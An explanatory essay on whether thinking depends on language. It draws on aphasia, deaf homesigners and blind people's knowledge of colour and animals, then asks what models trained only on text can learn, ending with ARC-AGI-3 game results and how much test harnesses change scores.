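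People can also have good language skills when other abilities are impaired. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities, but Fedorenko and colleagues report that their ability to understand words and build sentences is largely intact. Some people with brain damage speak normally but can no longer solve problems well. Command of language therefore does not guarantee good reasoning.

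The design of languages also gives some evidence that they developed for communication. In the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas," the distances between words that depend directly on each other add up to 13. With Japanese word order the total is 15, and with two other word orders, which few languages use, it would be 20 or 22. Short distances make sentences easier to say and understand, but this evidence is weak because they might also help someone who is thinking in words.

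Ambiguity provides a better argument against the idea that thoughts are simply sentences in the head. A listener can usually tell from the context whether "bank" means a riverbank or a business, so speakers can reuse the same short word. People thinking about a bank rarely have to ask themselves which kind they mean, so their thought contains something the word leaves out. The argument is strong, but it is no objection to the idea that words help people form or remember their thoughts.

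### When language might matter during development

Lupyan et al. agree that adults process language in a specialised part of the brain, but deny that this makes the rest of their thinking independent of language. They argue that separate areas come to handle sounds and grammar as people gain practice with a language. Someone who learned chemistry from textbooks can recall it without reading, and a brain scan would probably show her using different areas from those she used to read. Reading still contributed to how she came to think about chemistry.

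Separate systems can also influence each other. Lupyan et al. cite an experiment in which hearing a word helped people see an object they would otherwise have missed, although nobody regards vision as part of language. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, Ivanova describes areas next to the language network that respond to meaning in both words and pictures. She considers the two systems separate but interconnected, which would allow words to affect how people organise concepts.

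Research on understanding other minds shows that the effect of language on thought can depend on when a person has it. People with aphasia can generally still think about what others believe, so they don't need language each time they do it. Lupyan et al. suggest that language helps children acquire this ability, since people mostly find out what others are thinking by being told. If so, adults who lose their language should keep the ability, while people who grow up without a language should struggle.

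In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) asked deaf Nicaraguan homesigners to predict what another person would do. In one test, the person chose between two cookies and a plate of four that included fakes. Participants passed if they predicted that the person, who did not know about the fakes, would choose the plate of four. In another test, a matchbox secretly contained a key, and participants passed if they predicted that the person would pair the box with something to light, such as a candle, instead of with a padlock.

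None of the homesigners passed either test, but many people who had a language failed too. Of six users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, three passed the cookie test and one passed the matchbox test. Of eight unschooled Spanish speakers, four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. The pattern fits what Lupyan et al. expect, but the groups were small. It is also hard to believe that half the Spanish speakers did not know that people can be mistaken, so the tests may partly measure how used people are to being tested.

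Some psychologists think that grammar itself helps children understand beliefs. The sentence "Sam thinks that the box contains matches" can be true even if the box contains a key, so learning such sentences might teach a child to keep Sam's belief separate from the facts. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, there is some evidence that training children on these sentences helps them pass tests about false beliefs. But the training also gives children examples of people being wrong, which could help regardless of the grammar.

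Fedorenko and colleagues reply to the developmental argument by pointing out that the brain areas for language and reasoning are already separate in young children. They also stress that some deaf children with little or no language can still learn mathematics, compare relations and build a rich knowledge of the world. The lack of language does harm these children's development and delay some kinds of reasoning, but Fedorenko and colleagues attribute this to the loss of an important source of information.

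Brain scans of children are less decisive than they seem, because they show separate areas by about age four, when most children have been talking for years. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how these areas change between six months and three years, because children that young are hard to scan. Children learn their first few hundred words during this period, and Lupyan et al. would expect language to have some of its largest effects then.

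### Where the two sides disagree

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of language in aphasia impairs reasoning. Lupyan et al. cite a 2015 study by Juliana Baldo and colleagues in which people with aphasia did worse on problems that involve no words. Fedorenko and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues, which linked performance on such problems to damage in the multiple demand network rather than the language network. A stroke often damages both networks because they lie close together, so averaging over many patients cannot easily separate their effects.

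Individual patients who reason well despite severe aphasia are therefore more informative about whether adults need language to reason, because a single clear case is enough to show that someone can reason without it. These patients are strong evidence against the claim that language is necessary each time an adult reasons. But they spoke normally for decades before their brain damage, so they provide almost no evidence about how they learned to reason.

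The two sides also disagree about why names affect learning. Researchers could settle this by testing whether people with severe aphasia still learn categories faster when the features are easy to name. If they do, the advantage probably comes from something about the features themselves. If they don't, the result would support Lupyan et al., provided the patients had no damage to other brain areas needed for the task.

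The difference over number is mostly about what counts as language. Fedorenko and Gibson worked on the Pirahã experiments, and Gibson and Piantadosi wrote with colleagues in the Tsimane' study that language enables exact concepts of large numbers. In 2024, all three wrote that no tested form of thought requires language. Both claims can be true if people usually learn exact numbers through words but can later use them through other symbols and other parts of the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues make this point about numerals such as "9", which people can use without activating the language network.

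Lupyan et al. could accept nearly all of that. Their view requires only that people who learned the number words can do something that others can't, even if the language network is no longer involved. Fedorenko and colleagues ask which brain systems adults use to think, while Lupyan et al. ask how adults came to think as they do. Much of each side's evidence therefore doesn't count against the other.

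Fedorenko et al. and Lupyan et al. agree that language carries culture. Fedorenko et al. think humans probably would not have succeeded without the cumulative culture that language made possible, but they think people also had sophisticated minds and used language to share what those minds produced. Lupyan et al. think the abstractions people learn with their language also change how they reason, and that these abstractions contributed more to human achievements than the power of any individual brain.

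Evidence from counting supports Lupyan et al., at least if "language" includes other learned symbols. A Tsimane' adult who learns the words to count higher from other people can then keep track of quantities she previously had to estimate, without being told any new facts about them. The evidence for relations and categories is weaker, since it mostly shows that labels make a task easier for people or animals who might have managed it some other way.

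It is harder to tell how much words themselves contribute to abilities such as understanding false beliefs. A deaf child who grows up without a language misses both the words and nearly everything people would have used them to tell her, and studies of homesigners cannot separate the two losses. If most of the harm comes from missing information, the important question is how much people normally learn about the world from being told.

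## What can be learned about the world from words alone

One way to find out what words alone can teach is to study people who are blind from birth. They learn a full language and hear sighted people use it every day, but never see what words such as "yellow" refer to. John Locke thought they could learn little about colour this way. He argued that a blind woman could be told that marigolds are yellow and still believe that "yellow" described how marigolds feel to the touch.

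Locke was too pessimistic about what blind people can learn about colour. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind girl who knew at the age of four that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. They probably learn this from language, since colour can't be felt or heard. It is less clear how, because sighted people seldom explain such things.

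### What people born blind know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked about animals because most people know what an elephant or a shark looks like only from sight. They tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and recruited 35 more sighted people online. In the main task, participants sorted Braille or print cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour.

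For each group, Kim and colleagues calculated how often people put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated these frequencies between groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. They also measured how easy each feature is to describe, using an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles in few words and choose the same words.

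| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to put into words. This suggests that they don't learn mainly by remembering descriptions such as "flamingos are pink". Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds and that birds have feathers can infer that robins have feathers. Colour is harder to infer because animals of different kinds, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can all be white.

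The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted ones said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

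The high correlations for whole groups hide some large differences between individuals. When blind and sighted people ranked 13 animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical. But individual blind participants agreed with the online group's ranking only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for sighted participants. Both groups put elephants above bears and cows, but only the sighted group reliably put bears above cows. The blind participants had apparently learned the broad size classes from language, but less about how animals within a class differ.

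Animals may also be unusually hard to learn about from words alone. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared what blind and sighted people know about animals, objects they can handle, and objects they can't, and found the largest differences for animals.

### Learning from the company words keep

A blind person might also learn about appearance through distributional learning, which means learning from the words that other people use together. *Words and Worlds Both* gives the example of "apple" and "peach", which a learner could connect because both occur with "sweet", "juicy" and "round". Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) proposed in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* that learners can also pick up what things look like this way, because people tend to mention things that look alike in similar contexts.

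The invented counts below show how it could work for colour. Each number says how many sentences contain both words.

| | snow | fire | coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| red | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| cold | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| hot | 2 | 9 | 6 |

A common measure of how similar two rows are is the cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator is the product of the two rows' lengths, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length is 9 for "white" and 11 for "cold", so their similarity is (8 × 9 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 6)/(9 × 11), or 0.99. For "white" and "hot" it is only 0.49. A learner could therefore connect "white" with "cold" even if the two words never appeared in the same sentence, because both occur with "snow".

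Opposites can look similar on this measure. "Hot" and "cold" score 0.60 because people use both to talk about much the same things. To find where a colour lies between them, we can subtract the "cold" row from the "hot" row, which gives (−7, 7, 0), and take the cosine of each colour's row with the result. White scores −0.55 and red 0.55. "Coat" has no effect because it occurs equally often with "hot" and "cold".

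Computer programs that learn from which words appear together usually give each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust it until it helps predict the words nearby. In *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan compared embeddings learned from fiction with ratings by 12 people blind from birth and 150 sighted people. Participants rated nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Blind people varied more among themselves, but their average ratings were very close to those of sighted people, and the embeddings partly predicted both groups' ratings.

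To find where this information came from, van Paridon and Lupyan deleted sentences and retrained the program. Deleting those that contained both a colour and a word from one of the scales, about 1 per cent of the text, made no real difference to the predictions. Next they deleted sentences with linking words that people had suggested, such as "ice" for blue and cold. This removed 31 per cent of the text and made the predictions much worse. The smaller amount of text can't be the whole reason, because another deletion removed 80 per cent and harmed the predictions less. One of the most useful sentences for learning that blue is cold was about cold seaside air and didn't mention blue.

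### Inference or word patterns

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, applied embeddings to the animals from Kim's study. Their program could not reason from one fact to another, yet the similarities it found between animals correlated with how blind and sighted people had sorted them by shape, texture and colour. It also partly recovered which animals are related, so even if blind people infer appearance from kind, they might have learned the kinds from patterns in language. The embeddings held much less information about colour than about shape, and the blind participants were also weakest on colour.

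Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, replied that they had always accepted language as a source of knowledge about appearance, but doubted that people learn from it by tracking which words occur together. Blind and sighted people's answers were closer to each other than either group's were to the program's. The program also made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. This is evidence against the program as a model of people, but a better statistical learner might avoid such mistakes.

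A more serious weakness of the original argument from colour is that people rarely mention what everyone can see, so a feature can be easy to describe and still hard to learn about from descriptions. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours that described the same 30 animals. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". Blind people's poor knowledge of animal colours therefore doesn't show that they ignore descriptions, since they may have heard few accurate ones.

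Ostarek and colleagues also point out that people have to learn what kind of animal something is before they can infer anything from its kind, and probably do so through language. But their findings don't explain why blind people put an ostrich with a parrot, when sighted people think its shape is closer to a giraffe's. Blind people would have less reason to do this if they relied only on descriptions.

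Later experiments tested knowledge of things that people seldom describe but could work out. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind and sighted people have similar ideas about which objects share a colour, although only about half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. Both groups expected two stop signs to be the same colour more often than two cars. Someone can understand why stop signs need a standard colour without knowing which colour it is.

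In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours 60 objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Each blind person's guesses correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to objects that are more useful or appealing when colourful. One blind participant explained that colours in a fairy-tale book catch a child's attention.

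This looks like inference, because few people say how many colours a painkiller has. However, the language model GPT-4 gave similar answers, which had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. It also agreed fairly well with blind people about how much more colourful one object in a pair was than the other (0.60), but not clearly with sighted people (0.23). The words used about children's books may differ enough from those used about manuals for a learner to guess the answer without considering why anyone uses colour.

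That route is less plausible for people because they encounter much less language. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-3, an earlier model, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Blind adults have heard far less language, yet they agreed with sighted people slightly better than GPT-4 did. They probably learn broad associations and categories from how people talk, then reason from them to fill the gaps, but none of these experiments measures how much each contributes.

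### Sensory judgements from text

A model trained only on text learns about the world from words alone, unlike blind people, who have touched snow, heard music and tasted fruit. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compare the problem to landing on a planet whose inhabitants have gone and trying to work out what they saw and heard from a huge archive of text, which is all they left.

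Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, tones or other sensations are, and compared the answers with people's ratings. In these tests, the models received only written descriptions of the sensations, such as the frequency of a tone or the standard code for a colour on a screen. For each kind of sensation, the table gives the correlation between one model's ratings and people's ratings.

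| What the model compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the character of a sound) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Some of the lower figures partly reflect disagreement among people. When Marjieh and colleagues split the human ratings of consonants in half, the two halves correlated at only 0.63, so GPT-4's 0.57 was close to the highest correlation that could be expected. For pitch, the two halves correlated at 0.95.

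Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as more alike than notes slightly closer together. The models' similarity ratings showed the same jump at the octave. The models could have relied on a memorised table of note frequencies, so Marjieh and colleagues shifted the frequencies slightly away from those of standard notes. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings rose to 0.95.

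GPT-4 is an awkward test of learning from text because, according to Marjieh and colleagues, it also learned from images. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained on text alone, but a model that accepts only text may still have been trained on images. Images do not seem to be the main reason for GPT-4's success with colours, since it improved on the earlier models by about as much for colours (0.15) as for pitch (0.16), where pictures are little help. It also did no better when shown the colours (0.77) than when given their names (0.79).

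In another test, GPT-4 chose names for 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used both when it answered in Russian. But its categories differed somewhat from people's. In English, it called 46 of the colours turquoise, while turquoise was people's most common choice for only 15.

The models had an advantage that the visitor to the abandoned planet might lack. People have studied their own senses and written about the results, so a model can learn from textbooks that an octave doubles the frequency. GPT-4's explanations of its ratings mentioned octaves in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was twice the other. This knowledge still comes from text, and some of it took people centuries to discover. But the ratings don't show that a model could recover the same structure from novels and letters by people who had never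 written about acoustics.

### Words about the body

Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used to rate the same words. Seven of the scales, such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to imagine, did not mention a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the torso.

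They then checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's would. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of this, so a higher number means a more human-like model.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

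GPT-3.5 and PaLM are the better tests of what can be learned from text alone, because Xu and colleagues class the other two models as also trained on images. Neither GPT-3.5 nor PaLM matched people on any of the 11 scales for senses and movement. The models trained on images were also more like people on scales related to vision, which suggests that text had left something out. When Xu and colleagues compared how the words were related to each other, OpenAI's models did almost as well on the scales for the senses as on those that involve neither senses nor movement, and much worse only on the scales for movement, while Google's models did much worse on both senses and movement.

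These results are compatible with the high correlations for pitch and colour because the questions differ. Musicians and scientists have written a great deal about which tones sound alike, but hardly anyone has reason to write about how much they use their torso when they deal with a flower. A model can learn far more from text about what people discuss than about what they do with their bodies without comment, which includes much tacit knowledge.

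The ratings may understate what models know about the senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that extra training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's answers for other words. The model may already have had relevant knowledge and only needed to learn how people use the scale. But the extra ratings came from people with bodies, so they could have supplied some of the knowledge the model lacked.

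*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models came closer to human ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses, but still differed from people more than people differed from each other. GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o can process images and sound. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Newer models are not necessarily better evidence of what can be learned from text alone, because many also learn from images.

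### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however well it performs. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of language, from meaning, the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate. That intention usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that someone asks a friend to open. They conclude that a learner given only forms has no way to learn what speakers intend by them.

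In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply convincingly by praising the idea. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out what she should do.

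Van Paridon and Lupyan's work suggests that a learner can recover some of the structure of colour without seeing anything, because most people who write about colours have seen them and their sentences preserve some of that structure. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes testing how far this goes by comparing a text-only model with one that has access to the world. If the two represent a concept in measurably the same way, there is little reason to claim that the access matters for the questions being studied. By this standard, access seems to matter little for comparing colours but a good deal for rating bodily movement.

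The bear example in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment shows less than it seems to, because the octopus has read only two islanders' messages, which might never have mentioned a bear before the attack. The written record contains field guides, hunters' memoirs and advice on defending oneself with a stick, and a model could combine them into a useful answer. We need experiments to find out how well text can prepare a learner for a new problem, because Bender and Koller's definitions don't settle it.

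*Language writ large* has a stronger argument about connecting words with things. It calls this ability sensorimotor grounding and holds that language models completely lack it. In the invented table of colours, every number stays the same if we swap "white" with "red", "cold" with "hot" and "snow" with "fire". Someone who had only the table could learn that white goes with cold and red with hot, but not which pair describes actual snow.

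Real text has fewer symmetries of this kind, because people also write that snow melts and fire burns. With enough such sentences, there may be only one sensible way to match the words to the world. A learner still needs some contact with the world to do the matching. A blind woman can connect what she hears about white and red to the snow she has held and the fire she has felt, while a model trained only on text can connect it only to other words.

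Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn a useful reflection of meaning from form, and their argument doesn't rule out learning meaning from text combined with images or other evidence about the world. Their opponents don't need to claim that a text-only model can recognise red. Such a model can say whether red is closer to orange or to blue using only the relations between colours, which people have written down. It would also need a camera, and some training on which camera signals people call "red", to pick out the red cup on a table.

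## What these accounts predict about machines trained on text

A model that has learned only from text can compare colours it has never seen. Text also contains recipes, court judgments, proofs and love letters, so a model that learns to predict it might learn far more than a language. Researchers disagree about what such a model should be like. Lupyan et al. expect broad abilities much like people's. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and their colleagues expect something closer to a library catalogue. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum expects excellent results on some tasks and strange failures on much easier ones.

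### A compressed model of the human world

Lupyan et al. propose that language could help to make a machine intelligent, whereas AI researchers have traditionally treated language as a problem that a machine would solve once it was intelligent enough. A vocabulary compresses experience, because a word like "debt" stands for what thousands of situations have in common. The words people choose depend on how they see the world, so a network that predicts those words well enough has to reconstruct some of that view. Lupyan et al. call this view the human umwelt, a biologist's term for the world as a species perceives it and acts in it.

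Lupyan et al. draw part of their evidence from what networks learn during pretraining. They say that before training, networks have hardly any of the abilities that many researchers assumed a learner needs before it can acquire a language, and that networks acquire these abilities from text. One is systematicity, which means that a learner that understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary". Another is working out what speakers mean but don't say, as when "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window.

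They also cite evidence that models learn about causes, which many psychologists thought required acting on the world. Someone who only watches a barometer fall before storms can't tell whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. Text may get around this problem because it includes reports of what happened when people tried things.

If Lupyan et al. are right, machines trained on text should gain a broad range of abilities, since people use language to discuss nearly everything they do. The benefits of learning from language should be largest for abilities that are especially human, such as drawing analogies, understanding other minds and learning skills that have nothing to do with survival. For the kinds of intelligence people share with other animals, Lupyan et al. think that data without language should be enough, and usually better. Their account is hard to refute, though, because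 it concerns a "sufficiently powerful" learner. If a model fails at something, a defender can say that the model was too small or had too little text, so a failure counts against the account only if it persists as models grow.

### A cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues agree that the written record holds an enormous amount of knowledge, but deny that a model trained on it is an intelligent agent. An agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its beliefs when it finds new evidence, and comes up with new goals. They class these models instead as cultural technologies, which pass on and reorganise what agents have already found out.

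Farrell and colleagues compare large models with markets as well as with print. A buyer who sees the price of tin rise can learn that tin has become scarcer without knowing which mine has flooded. The price is a useful summary, but nobody can recover the details from it. A language model summarises text in a similar way, and unlike a catalogue it can also rewrite what it summarises, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Farrell and colleagues argue that someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

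Cosma Shalizi, the statistician among them, puts this more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025). A model estimates which text is likely to follow a prompt, and it can handle a prompt nobody has written before by treating it like similar ones. In Shalizi's view, this involves no beliefs, goals, reasoning or planning. If a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

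Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in a form others can use. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people learn although they could never have invented it. Lupyan et al. make the same point about number words, so both sides trace a model's abilities to the work of earlier people. They disagree about whether a system that has absorbed this work can solve problems those people never faced.

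Farrell and colleagues expect models trained on text to predict best in situations that are common in their data and badly in those that are rare or entirely new, because training favours good predictions on average. They also argue that more data and computing power will not turn models of this design into agents, although they accept that some future machine could be one.

### Whose culture a model inherits

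Lupyan et al. write of "the world through human eyes", but people see the world differently, and some write far more than others. The Pirahã have left hardly any text of their own. Much of what a model can learn about how Tukanoans prepare manioc probably comes from anthropologists who visited them.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that a statistical model gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. It will therefore do worse with small groups and people who are poorly represented in the text, and this may not be apparent from its output.

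Suppose, for example, that 99 per cent of the text about some custom comes from a country where 90 per cent of people approve of it, and 1 per cent from a country where only 20 per cent do. If nothing in a passage reveals where it comes from, the best prediction gives approval a probability of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.89. That is very close to the actual rate of 0.9 in the first country but far from the rate of 0.2 in the second.

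We can measure the difference with the penalty used in pretraining. Predicting 0.89 for everyone, instead of each country's true rate of approval, adds about 0.0003 to the average penalty on text from the first country and 1.3 on text from the second. Across all the text, it adds only 0.013.

A passage often reveals its origin through its language or a place name, and a good enough model can learn to use such clues. But on this topic, using them can reduce the penalty by at most 0.013, and many other improvements will reduce it more. A user who asks a general question may also give no clue, and will then get the majority's answer. A model can therefore contain a good deal of knowledge about a minority's views and still leave them out unless someone asks.

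People also shape models after pretraining. Farrell and colleagues point out that developers rely on tens of thousands of workers to rate answers, so the model learns from these workers' judgements. Developers can also introduce gaps on purpose. Farrell and Shalizi mention Chinese models such as DeepSeek, whose training steers them away from direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

A library also holds more books by some peoples than by others, so none of this is unique to machines. But a library's readers can see who wrote each book, whereas a chatbot's answer usually blends many sources into a single voice. Farrell and colleagues suggest that developers could counter this by building several models with different perspectives to debate one another.

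### A mind that already models the world

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) draws on animals and babies to argue that brains are built from the start to model the world. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousandth the size of ours, yet it can find its way around obstacles it has never met. Brains estimate the world's current state, imagine what different actions would lead to, and choose the action whose expected rewards most outweigh its expected drawbacks. Language then extends this ability enormously, because people can build new models from what others tell them.

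He and his colleagues have built small systems on this plan. In one, a language model translates a sentence such as "Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay" into a line of computer code. The system combines this code with assumptions, for example that athletes differ in strength and don't always try equally hard, to make a small program that simulates races. The program, rather than the language model, then works out how strong Sam probably is by finding which strengths would make the reported results likely.

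This system's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model alone, especially after a surprising new fact, such as an athlete catching a stomach virus between races. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. In the areas where such models predict people best, scientists wrote at least some of the code by hand, and he acknowledges that nobody writes the code in a child's head.

If a developer instead starts with text and hopes that a model of the world will emerge, Tenenbaum expects uneven ability, which people in the field call "jagged". He gives three examples:

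- OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, did as well as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on a very hard mathematics contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully.
- A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on that contest but less than 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders.
- In a study from January 2025, models that accept images could name the colours of blocks in a picture but were poor at judging whether the stack would fall.

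These results are good evidence that abilities don't develop in the same order in models as in children. But they come from models that OpenAI and others have since replaced. Showing that a newer model can play tic-tac-toe would settle little, because developers can fix a single failure by training on it. To test Tenenbaum's claim, researchers need a task that nobody has prepared the model for.

### Form and function

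Tenenbaum also helped develop a distinction that researchers often use to describe this unevenness. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) separates formal competence, or getting the language itself right, from functional competence, or using it to do things in the world. English speakers need formal competence to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", with a plural verb although the nearest noun is singular. They need functional competence to reason about the dogs, keep track of where they are, or persuade someone else to feed them.

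The distinction between formal and functional competence comes from the brain evidence that Fedorenko and colleagues rely on. Mahowald and colleagues argue that predicting the next word is enough for a model to master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. Formal competence improved dramatically as models received more data. Functional competence improved less consistently, so developers began to add other kinds of training.

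Lupyan et al. accept that grammar and medical diagnosis involve different mechanisms in language models. Researchers have found specialised circuits for tasks such as making verbs agree with nouns, and models probably diagnose patients in some other way. But Lupyan et al. don't think this makes the diagnoses independent of language, because the models learned medicine from text.

This is a fair objection if "independent" refers to how the model learned, and it repeats their reply to the brain scans. But it doesn't show that text can teach every functional skill. Mahowald and colleagues accept that people convey much of their knowledge and reasoning through language, so a model can learn it that way. The remaining dispute is about how far a model can get before text runs out of useful information.

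In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning, offers another reason for models to be uneven. He suggests that language models may copy the results of human thinking from the traces it has left in text, which he describes as an indirect way of "scanning human brains". A simple training procedure could then produce human-like abilities even if people learn in a different way.

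He thinks this explains why models that learn to predict video have achieved less than language models. A video model has to learn about the physical world from recordings, as people learn from experience, while a language model can copy ideas that people have already worked out. If he is right, a language model can learn many of our conclusions without our ability to reach them.

The table shows what each account implies about machines trained on text. The entries are inferences from the arguments, since none of these researchers stated their predictions in this form.

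| Account | Should be easy | Should be hard | Should be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupyan et al. | Reasoning with abstractions that have names, on almost any subject | Skills that people share with animals and seldom describe | Nothing that is distinctively human |
| Farrell and colleagues | Finding, summarising and recombining what many people have written | Anything rare in the text or new to it | Goals of its own, and beliefs it tests against the world |
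| Tenenbaum | Fluent language, and expert tasks close to the training data | Simple tasks in unfamiliar settings | A dependable general ability to model new situations |
| Levine | Skills whose results people have written down | Learning about the physical world from raw experience | The human way of learning from experience |

### Games without words

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a test that distinguishes between these accounts better than any exam. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, most of which the foundation keeps private. Players get no explanation of the rules or the aim. They see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and have at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell.

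The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They depend only on what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and can bounce, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals. Tenenbaum thinks people have such knowledge before they learn to speak. The designers tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike any existing game, so that stored solutions from other people would be of little use.

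Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore does not mean that everyone could solve every game.

A system's score for each level depends on how many actions it needs:

score = (*h*/*a*)²

*h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and *a* is the number the system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first contributes a fifteenth of the total.

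The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A system would get about that score if it completed only the first level of one game out of 13, as efficiently as people do. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent. Farrell and colleagues would expect such low scores in entirely new situations, and Tenenbaum would expect them from a system that learned from text before it could model the world.

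Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model can carry over between turns. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

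A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the standard harness. A model that forgets what each key does has to work it out again every few turns, so some of the low scores measured memory more than reasoning.

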